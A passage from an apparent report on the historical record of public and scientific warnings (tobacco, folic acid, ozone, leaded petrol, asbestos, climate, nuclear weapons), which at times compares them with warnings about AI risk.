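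Friends and neighbours also seem to have mattered. In cities where educated people mostly lived near one another, women with four more years of schooling became nearly 4 percentage points less likely to smoke after the report. In less segregated cities, the drop was under 1 point. Neighbours may have passed on the news, or made it easier to stop by not smoking themselves. The pattern was similar in Britain after the Royal College of Physicians published a report in 1962. According to *Smoking, Information and Education*, smoking fell among people with more schooling, but owning a television made no difference.

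In the United States, the education gap in smoking during pregnancy widened until the 1980s but had returned to its 1960s level by 2006. By then, smokers faced higher taxes and bans on smoking in public places as well as warnings. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 26.5% in 1992, according to *Federal cigarette smoking rate dips below 10%* (2026) by UW-CTRI, a tobacco research centre at the University of Wisconsin. It was 9% in 2025, based on preliminary survey results reported in Stobbe's *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (2026).

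Holford and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths*, modelled how many Americans would have died if tobacco control had never begun. They estimated that tobacco control prevented 8.0 million early deaths between 1964 and 2012, while smoking still killed 17.7 million people. The share of deaths prevented rose from 11% in the first decade to 48% between 2004 and 2012, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago*.

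The estimate of 8 million lives includes the effects of taxes, bans, advertising limits and help with quitting as well as information, so the 1964 report can't be credited with all of them. The first-decade figure doesn't isolate the effect of information either, since smoking can take decades to kill and people who quit in 1964 might otherwise have died in the 1980s. Warner's 4 to 5%, however, understates the report's total effect, because legislators would have had less reason to tax and restrict cigarettes if they had not believed that smoking kills. The report's largest effect may have been to make those laws possible, but they took decades to pass.

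### Alcohol labels and folic acid

Since 1989, US law has required alcoholic drinks to carry a label about the dangers of drinking during pregnancy and before driving. The print is small and the wording has hardly changed. Many Americans learned that the label existed, but researchers found little sign that they drank less because of it.

A trial in Yukon, a territory in northern Canada, suggests that the design of the label was part of the problem. In 2017 the government liquor store in the capital began putting large, colourful labels on its bottles, one of which warned that alcohol can cause cancer. Alcohol producers objected, and the territory stopped the trial after about a month, then later resumed it without the cancer label. *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020) found that sales of labelled drinks fell compared with sales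 of drinks that had no new label, a better result than the American one. However, the trial involved only one store, and the producers' objections brought the cancer warning a lot of press coverage, which may have put some people off drinking by itself.

Folic acid allows a more direct comparison between giving advice and changing the product. This B vitamin prevents many cases of spina bifida and related birth defects, but only if a woman takes enough of it before conception and in the first weeks of pregnancy, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. In 1992 US health authorities advised all women who could become pregnant to take it. From 1998 the government required manufacturers to add it to enriched flour and other grain products.

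*International Retrospective Cohort Study of Neural Tube Defects in Relation to Folic Acid Recommendations* (Botto et al., 2005) compared the rates of neural tube defects before and after several countries advised women to take folic acid. It found no detectable improvement from advice alone. In the United States and Canada, the rates fell after manufacturers began adding folic acid to flour. The science was the same in both cases, and the pills were cheap. Advice required millions of women to act early and consistently, whereas the rule on flour required a change from far fewer producers.

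### Campaigns and warnings that may have done harm

People can notice and remember a campaign that does not reduce harm. During Britain's campaign against heroin in the 1980s, a market research agency surveyed 700 people aged 13 to 20 before and after the advertisements. *Just say know*, a history of British drug education, reports that 95% had heard of the campaign. They knew more about the risks and said they were less likely to accept heroin from a friend. More of them also believed, wrongly, that heroin users inevitably die. These results measure beliefs and intentions, not heroin use, and the teenagers may have given the answers they thought the government wanted.

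From 1998 the US government paid for a large national advertising campaign to keep young people off marijuana and other drugs. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (Hornik and colleagues, 2008) followed a national sample of young people through four rounds of interviews. Most of the analyses showed no effect. In a few, those who had seen more of the advertisements later had weaker intentions to avoid marijuana and were more likely to start using it. One possible reason is that the constant advertising led teenagers to believe that most people their age were smoking marijuana.

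The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that the campaign failed. Almost every young person in the country saw the advertisements, so the evaluators had no unexposed group for comparison, and teenagers who remembered more of the advertisements may have differed in other ways. When researchers run many analyses, a few may point to harm by chance. Still, the campaign was expensive and well known, and its evaluators could not find the intended benefit.

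The dispute over antidepressants is more serious. In 2004 the FDA ordered manufacturers to add a black-box warning, its most prominent kind, to the drugs' labels because young people taking them in clinical trials had reported suicidal thoughts and behaviour more often than those taking a placebo. No one in the trials had died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, but many doctors and families avoided the drugs instead. Prescriptions also fell among adults, whom the original warning did not cover.

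An accurate warning can do harm if people respond to it in a way that is more dangerous than the original risk. Suppose a hypothetical drug causes one death and prevents three among every 100,000 patients. If half of the patients stop taking it, there will be half a death fewer from the drug but one and a half more from the untreated illness.

Stephen Soumerai, who had credited the press with reducing Reye's syndrome, came to think that something like this had happened. For a 2024 systematic review, he and his colleagues selected studies that tracked trends before and after the warnings. They concluded that depressed young people received fewer diagnoses and less treatment after the warnings, doctors did not monitor them more closely, and suicidal behaviour and suicides increased.

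Defenders of the warning reply that the trials assigned patients at random, so they show the drugs' effects more reliably than national trends do. Suicide is rare among the young, and its rate depends on many things besides prescriptions. Some of the studies that reported harm from the warning used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts, which critics consider a poor measure. Both sides could be partly right, because a drug can raise the risk for some patients in the first weeks and lower it for most over a year.

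The fall in treatment is well established, but the rise in deaths is probable at best. Soumerai used much the same method in both cases, so anyone who trusts it for aspirin can't entirely dismiss it for antidepressants. The evidence for aspirin is stronger, though, because Reye's syndrome almost vanished and few other causes could have produced such a large change. Parents who stopped using aspirin also had an equally good substitute, but many depressed teenagers did not.

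### Pooled studies and false alarms

Single cases are easy to cherry-pick, but *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of many experiments in which participants read or watched a frightening message. On average, these messages had a moderate effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message also described a remedy participants could use, and when they had to do something once, such as get vaccinated, rather than repeatedly.

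The findings of Tannenbaum and colleagues agree with only part of Witte's model, in which a severe threat without a remedy leads to denial. Messages without a remedy worked less well, but the researchers identified no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. The experiments do not fully test denial, though, because people who see the same message at home can switch it off.

Real campaigns have smaller effects than these experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns on Behavior Change in the United States* (Snyder et al., 2004) found that the average campaign changed the behaviour of only a small part of its audience. Campaigns that publicised enforcement, such as fines for not wearing a seat belt, had larger effects. People also took up new habits more readily than they gave up old ones. Soumerai and colleagues describe a programme against heart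 disease in three Californian communities, where the mass media achieved little lasting change until the organisers added face-to-face counselling.

News stories sometimes have a stronger effect than planned campaigns, particularly if people can switch to another product. For five or six months after bad publicity about the contraceptive pill and the coil, women gave them up at a higher rate. Sales of American apples fell sharply in 1989 after reports about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on them. Shoppers responded quickly because they could buy another fruit, and would have done so regardless of how large the danger was.

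Repeated warnings can also lose their effect if the harm usually doesn't occur. Most US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado strikes the warned area before the warning expires. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries in places with different histories of false alarms, controlling for each tornado's strength and other factors that affect casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, presumably because residents were less inclined to take shelter.

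This is a better test than asking people whether they are tired of warnings, because it measures casualties. But it doesn't justify issuing as few warnings as possible, because forecasters who wait until they are certain will miss some tornadoes or leave people too little time to reach shelter. The best number of warnings depends on how much each false alarm weakens people's response to the next warning.

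### Remedies within the hearer's reach

Warnings reduced harm most clearly when the people who heard them could immediately protect themselves or their children with a simple step that cost almost nothing. They did less for smokers, who had to overcome an addiction, and for women who had to take a vitamin before they knew they needed it. This pattern comes from a few cases that differ in many other ways, but the pooled studies are mostly consistent with it.

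The large effects of the aspirin and infant-sleep warnings are a poor guide to what a similar warning about AI would achieve. Most members of the public cannot protect themselves from AI risk by choosing a different product. There is also no simple remedy to recommend, because researchers disagree about what would make advanced AI safe, and a company ahead of its rivals would have to give up its lead to adopt one.

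The condition comes closer to being met for some other audiences and some smaller dangers. The head of an AI company can decide not to release a model. An employee can refuse to work on one, although the company may find somebody else. If researchers warn that criminals are using AI to exploit a software fault, organisations that run the software can install a patch, and the warning then works much like the one about aspirin.

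For the larger dangers, smoking and folic acid are closer comparisons, because most of the benefit came after governments changed what companies could sell or what everyone had to pay. A small number of companies make the most advanced AI, so a rule could address the danger at its source without changing the habits of millions of people. But the flour rule also bound each producer's domestic competitors, whereas AI companies have foreign rivals too. Smoking laws also took decades, and millions of people died while the public and governments slowly responded. If AI is as dangerous as some researchers think, a response that slow could come too late.

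## Scientists' warnings about chemicals and pollution

Like the rule on folic acid, warnings about pollution work mainly by changing what companies make. In the four cases below, the scientists were right about the hazard, but governments took four to fifty years to set their first binding limits.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. In June 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, predicted in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs, and few scientists supported the two chemists in public. But ozone was already a political concern, which *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*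 traces to an earlier American debate about building a fleet of supersonic airliners.

Shoppers and some manufacturers acted before the government did. The household spray maker SC Johnson, by its own account, dropped CFCs from its aerosols worldwide in 1975. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), CFC emissions from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. That is a drop of 41% before the ban took effect. Regulators also planned warning labels, which CPSC, the US consumer safety agency, hoped would encourage shoppers to cut back voluntarily.

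Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because a few manufacturers had started switching to other propellants before 1974, but the warning is the most likely reason for most of it. As with aspirin, people could easily switch, here to a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant. They could not as easily choose the coolant in their refrigerators, and industry's use of CFCs in foams and solvents was growing. Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, judged the national spray-can bans of the 1970s inadequate.

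DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted further limits. In a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, it promised to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The next month, a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company, records both statements and reports that DuPont started an industry lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, in 1980.

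In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". The loss was much larger than existing models could explain. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* says the public attention that followed created an opportunity for action, and 20 countries signed a framework treaty the same year. In 1987 DuPont still told Congress that there was no imminent crisis. That September governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required them to end almost all of it. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs.

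DuPont and the other producers said that they had simply followed the science. *There's money in the air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, argues instead that the company stood to gain, because CFCs were becoming less profitable, it had identified promising alternatives, and international rules would create a market for them. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, found that DuPont and the British firm ICI helped shape their governments' negotiating positions. According to what Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, calls conventional wisdom, scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty, and companies then invented substitutes. An article from Dialogue Earth objects that progress on substitutes was making policy easier long before the treaty.

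These accounts weaken the case that public pressure alone produced the treaty, but they don't show that the warning was unnecessary. Few customers will pay more for a new coolant if the old one is legal and seems safe. DuPont could profit from the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs, and *There's money in the air* counts the threat of American regulation and the political impact of the ozone hole among the causes of the treaty. The small number of producers also helped, since a company with a good substitute gains from a rule that binds its competitors. No AI company has found a reliably safe way to build advanced systems, but one that did might support strict rules for the same reason.

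Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and related chemicals, and their production grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, that world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

This is an estimate of what regulation achieved. The effect of the 1974 warning must be smaller, because scientists in Antarctica would probably have found the hole anyway, and somebody would eventually have worked out the cause. Molina and Rowland provided the explanation eleven years before the hole was discovered, which is one reason governments needed only two years after the discovery to agree on a treaty with limits. Without their warning, the treaty might have come five or ten years later. That delay would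 have caused much less damage than having no treaty, but still a good deal, because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades.

### Leaded petrol

DuPont was also involved in leaded petrol, as was Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who later invented CFCs. Midgley discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which the fuel ignites too early. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* dates the first warning to 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The surgeon general asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that it had considered the danger very seriously, although nobody had collected experimental data.

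In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and the oil company Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising. Lead soon killed about a dozen workers at their plants. Newspapers printed pictures of other workers in straitjackets, and New York State banned the fuel.

In May 1925 the surgeon general held a conference on leaded petrol that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Ethyl's president called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned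 that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the companies that profited from the additive paid for all the studies of it.

The warnings of 1925 followed deaths, made front-page headlines, had the backing of eminent scientists and led to a temporary halt to sales. They still failed, because no public body was responsible for continuing the work once newspapers stopped covering the issue.

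Alcohol could have replaced the lead in petrol. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol with 30% alcohol and praised the blend, although he expected alcohol from farm waste to be expensive. By April 1925 he and his superior at General Motors insisted that lead was the only material available. Alcohol would have earned their companies much less. A substitute therefore speeds up regulation when existing producers can profit from it, as DuPont could from the replacements for CFCs, but producers have a reason to deny that a substitute exists when it would benefit someone else.

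Robert Kehoe, who directed the industry's laboratory, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be very harmful. Critics pointed out that the other workers might have been breathing the fumes too. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them as well, and repeated his conclusion. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising the safety of leaded petrol.

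The challenge eventually came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had established the age of the Earth, kept finding lead contamination in his samples. He measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies, and he and his colleagues concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much of it as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. According to Needleman and Gee, Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl and then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry, and trustees of his university asked his department's chairman to dismiss him. Patterson testified to the Senate in 1966. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman 1998) treats the dispute between the two men as representative of the whole struggle over leaded petrol,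 which took two years to introduce and about 60 to remove.

The timing of the American phase-out owed much to catalytic converters, because lead ruins the platinum inside them. In 1970 General Motors, which had sold Ethyl, announced that it would fit new cars with converters to meet the Clean Air Act. The EPA feared that lead would return if somebody found a replacement for platinum, so in 1973 it also limited lead on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued and eventually lost. In 1979 Herbert Needleman published a study linking the lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence. Between 1976 and 1980 refiners halved the lead they added to petrol, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

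Needleman, one of the two historians, also took part in the events, and the industry had attacked him personally. His verdict on his opponents is therefore not neutral, but the dates and blood measurements don't depend on it. He also recalled a dinner, with plenty of wine, at which a DuPont employee told him that the company had never developed a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off, so it would not spend $100 million on the research. If this is true, better evidence about children's health would not have changed DuPont's position, but the account rests on Needleman's memory of that evening.

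Germany and Britain provide a rough test of whether public pressure was necessary to reduce lead in petrol. Quiet scientific advice was enough in Germany, but it took a public campaign to overcome the opposition in Britain. Both governments received the advice around 1971. Germany limited lead to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976, without much public pressure, although newspapers there had covered the danger since the 1960s. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, delayed even the first of these limits, and in 1981 it decided against lead-free petrol. Then a campaign called CLEAR, supported by a millionaire, publicised the science and lobbied politicians. When a royal commission recommended lead-free petrol in April 1983, the government accepted within half an hour. Nigel Haigh, who recounts this episode, attributes the speed to the campaign and an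 approaching election.

Poorer countries took much longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and the last of them, Algeria, stopped in July 2021. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, though UNEP led the final campaign and has an interest in a large number. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* reports that UNEP's estimate of the economic gain, about $2.4 trillion a year, comes from a 2010 study.

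The delay did great harm. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels in early childhood above the level that concerned doctors in 2015. By their estimate, lead had lowered Americans' IQ by an average of 2.6 points, and by an average of 5.9 points among those born between 1966 and 1970. The figures for children before 1976 are less certain because they had to infer blood levels from leaded petrol sales. Paint and pipes also contributed, but petrol was the main source in those decades.

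### Asbestos

The first warning about asbestos came in 1898 from Lucy Deane, one of the British government's first women factory inspectors. She reported that asbestos dust consisted of sharp, jagged particles and injured the people who breathed it. Her warning appeared in an official report that neither the public nor most of the workers would have seen. Britain limited dust in some factories in 1931, after a survey found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the workers examined. The rules did not protect builders, dockers or others who handled asbestos outside those factories.

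Asbestos diseases can take 20 to 50 years to appear, so companies could sell asbestos for decades before most of the harm was visible. They also tried to keep the danger quiet. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer told another manufacturer's lawyer that the less they said about asbestos, the better. Needleman and Gee report that researchers in early studies of asbestos workers replaced "cancer" with the less familiar words "tumour" or "malignancy" at the manufacturers' request.

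In the 1960s medical researchers found high rates of cancer in insulation workers, and mesothelioma, an otherwise rare cancer, in people who had only lived near asbestos mines. Lawsuits and union campaigns followed. Britain banned two forms of asbestos in 1985 and the last in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. The American EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991, and the agency did not ban the last form still in use until 2024. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma in the hundreds of thousands.

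Deane's warning reached officials who had some power to act, so a lack of publicity can't fully explain the delay. But workers who had never heard of the danger could not demand protection from it, and the strongest restrictions came after workers and their lawyers learned about it.

### Climate

Climate change is different because almost everybody has heard the warning. Scientific advisers told the US president in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000, but few people outside science paid attention. On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the warming was not natural variation. His testimony was front-page news. A few days later, participants at a conference in Toronto urged an international response. Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate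 Change, which was soon investigating policies for governments to adopt, according to Resources for the Future's *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change*.

Hansen's testimony therefore quickly achieved the first steps from a warning to a lower risk, but emissions kept rising. The world released about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1988 and more than 37 billion in 2024. Fossil-fuel companies funded groups that disputed the science, as the lead industry had funded Kehoe's laboratory. American opinion also divided by party. In the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to tell pollsters that warming had begun, but ten years later Democrats were much more likely to say so.

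Party division is only part of the explanation, though. In July 1997, when the gap between the parties' voters was still small, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted poorer countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators of both parties objected to costs that competitors such as China would avoid. That December, negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Countries faced a prisoner's dilemma, which more public awareness would not have resolved.

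AI Impacts reports mixed evidence on whether extreme weather makes people more concerned about the climate, and even less clear evidence on whether it affects policy. Floods and heatwaves look much like past ones, whereas the ozone hole was new and had an obvious cause.

Total emissions nevertheless understate what the warnings achieved. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2020, and more than a fifth of the new cars sold in 2024 were electric. The European Union's emissions are more than a third below their 1990 level. UN estimates of warming this century under existing policies have fallen from 3–3.5°C in 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, to 2.8°C in 2025. That much warming would still be dangerous, but each tenth of a degree avoided prevents some harm.

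Warnings are part of the reason solar power is now cheap. Germany began paying generous subsidies for it in 2000, partly out of concern for the climate, and Chinese factories then expanded to meet the demand. Governments also wanted jobs and less dependence on imported fuel, so some of this would have happened without any warning. A few governments could make solar power cheaper for everyone without waiting for others to agree, whereas a country that limits its emissions alone puts itself at a disadvantage. The same may hold for AI, since one government can pay for safety research even if its rivals refuse to slow down.

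### The "Late lessons" reports and false alarms

These four histories come from a literature that mostly records warnings people should have heeded. The best-known collection is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors of the first volume asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did or failed to do about it. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the editors' conclusion that a lack of political will "seems to be an even more important factor" than a lack of trusted information.

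Lead and asbestos fit that conclusion well, but the editors chose the cases knowing how they had turned out. Every case in the first volume was a correct warning that governments had neglected, and only five of the 34 cases in the two European Environment Agency volumes describe timely precaution. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are right, and governments ignore 14 of those 20. An editor who collects the 14 will find that the scientists were right every time and that delay was always harmful. The collection would look the same if 90 of the 100 warnings had been right, so readers cannot use it to judge how often to believe a warning.

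The editors knew about this problem. For the 2001 volume they invited industry representatives to suggest cases in which governments had taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist, but found none convincing enough to include. The second volume therefore has a chapter on the subject. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms or overregulation, and looked up what scientific reviews had since concluded. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted and there was later at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list divides as follows:

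| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
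| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with neglected warnings, and suspected that some companies deliberately label real dangers as scares.

The count overstates how often the people giving warnings were right. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of it, published in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox argued that its criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real, for instance by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. The 28 "real" risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner accept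 that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they expect false alarms to remain a small minority.

Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also requires that a government regulated in response to the warning, so it excludes some false warnings. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, and many British parents refused the vaccine because of it, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. If we leave out the 32 unsettled cases, 4 of the remaining 56 were false alarms by this definition. If all 11 unregulated alarms had also been false, which is unlikely, the figure would be 15 of 56. Neither fraction applies to warnings in general, because the list contains only warnings that somebody had already disputed.

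The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the experts President Ford consulted unanimously supported vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came. The direct cost was more than $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

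One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought that distributing it would then take too long. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter similarly asked for the means to control the pace of AI development before anyone had decided to use them. Preparing in this way wastes less than acting immediately if the danger turns out to be small, but it helps only if people can recognise the danger in time to use what they have prepared.

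### The four cases compared

The table lists the first credible warning in each case, with years counted from that date. The climate case starts in 1965 because Hansen's later testimony publicised a danger that scientists had already described.

| | Ozone | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1974, from chemical theory | 1922, from what was known about lead | 1898, from injured workers and a look at the dust | 1965, from physics and measurements of the air |
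| Who spread it | The two chemists, journalists | Doctors and journalists in the 1920s, Patterson and Needleman later, CLEAR in Britain | Factory inspectors, then doctors, unions and lawyers | Hansen, UN bodies, journalists, campaigners |
| Years until binding action | 4 to the US aerosol ban, 13 to a treaty | 50 to German limits, 99 to the end of worldwide use | 33 to British dust rules, 101 to a full British ban | 32 to a treaty with limits for rich countries, and no binding worldwide limit |
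| What broke the delay | The ozone hole, the threat of US rules, profitable substitutes | Catalytic converters, independent research, public pressure in Britain | Studies of cancer, lawsuits | Subsidies and cheap clean energy, in part |
| Harm avoided or suffered | Avoided: most of the ozone layer's loss by 2065 | Suffered: 2.6 IQ points per American alive in 2015 | Suffered: hundreds of thousands of deaths | Suffered and growing, though projected warming has fallen |

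Companies' interests fit the speed of government action better than public attention does. Governments moved fastest on CFCs, where a few producers stood to gain from the replacement, and slowly on lead, where a known replacement would have cost the producers their profits. Public attention doesn't explain the difference, since climate change has had the most attention and there is still no worldwide limit on emissions, while Germany restricted lead with little public pressure.

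The timing of the warnings may partly explain why governments seemed to act faster on ozone than on lead. German and American limits on lead and the American ban on CFC aerosols all came between 1972 and 1978, soon after rich countries had created environmental agencies and given them legal powers. The warning about lead came about 50 years before that, while Molina and Rowland published four years after the United States had set up the EPA. With only four cases, we can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of having few producers and a profitable substitute.

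Public funding for research also mattered. Industry paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol for 40 years, so journalists and legislators could find almost no independent evidence. DuPont also disputed the science on ozone, but it never controlled the measurements, and its objections lost most of their influence within a few years of the discovery of the ozone hole. AI companies employ many of the researchers who know their most advanced models best. A government that wants to check those researchers' warnings, or their employers' reassurances, will need its own experts and access to the models before a crisis begins.

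## Scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons and genetic research

The physicists who built the atomic bomb understood it better than anyone else, and they worked for the government they wanted to warn. In the 1970s, biologists warned about experiments they were planning themselves. Many of the researchers who now warn about AI also build it. The physicists faced a further difficulty that does not arise with spray cans, because a country that gave up the bomb could not be sure its rivals would do the same.

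### The Franck Report and international control

In June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists in Chicago sent the US government a secret report. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The scientists wanted to demonstrate it first to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that if the United States attacked by surprise, it would lose the trust it needed to negotiate an agreement on nuclear weapons.

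Without an agreement, the scientists expected an arms race to start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the scientists' warnings were more accurate than the forecasts of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project.

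The Chicago scientists were right, but they had no access to the people deciding, and scientists who had access disagreed with them. James Franck took their report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was away. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), nobody knows whether Stimson ever saw the scientists' report. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note objecting that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. A government committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and its four scientific advisers, including Compton, saw no acceptable alternative. The physicist Leo Szilard then collected more than 130 signatures for a petition, which neither Stimson nor President Truman saw before Hiroshima.

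Once the bomb was no longer secret, the scientists could speak openly. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave interviews and radio talks, and sent about thirty colleagues to lobby in Washington. They helped defeat a bill that would have left atomic energy under military control, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead.

They also wanted international control of atomic energy, and public pressure led Truman to accept it in principle. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, largely drafted a plan for an international authority to control the most dangerous materials and plants. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. According to a history by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the original drafters had left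 out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported Baruch's proposals, but the Soviet Union abstained and could veto them in the Security Council.

Better communication would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. American opinion was also against sharing the secret. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share it, even though 90% agreed with the scientists that it would not last. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail.

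Zaidi and Dafoe think AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons in some respects. Outsiders can detect nuclear tests fairly easily. Extra bombs also add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas the advantage from better AI has no obvious limit. But they also think today's great powers have more in common, and know more about each other, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

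### Fallout and the test ban

Fallout from tests gave people a reason to fear nuclear weapons even without a war. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much more powerful than its designers expected, and radioactive dust sickened Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The next year the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

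The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started in 1957. Rotblat had worked on the Manhattan Project. At these meetings scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk about arms control away from the press. The campaign against nuclear testing was much more public. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests.

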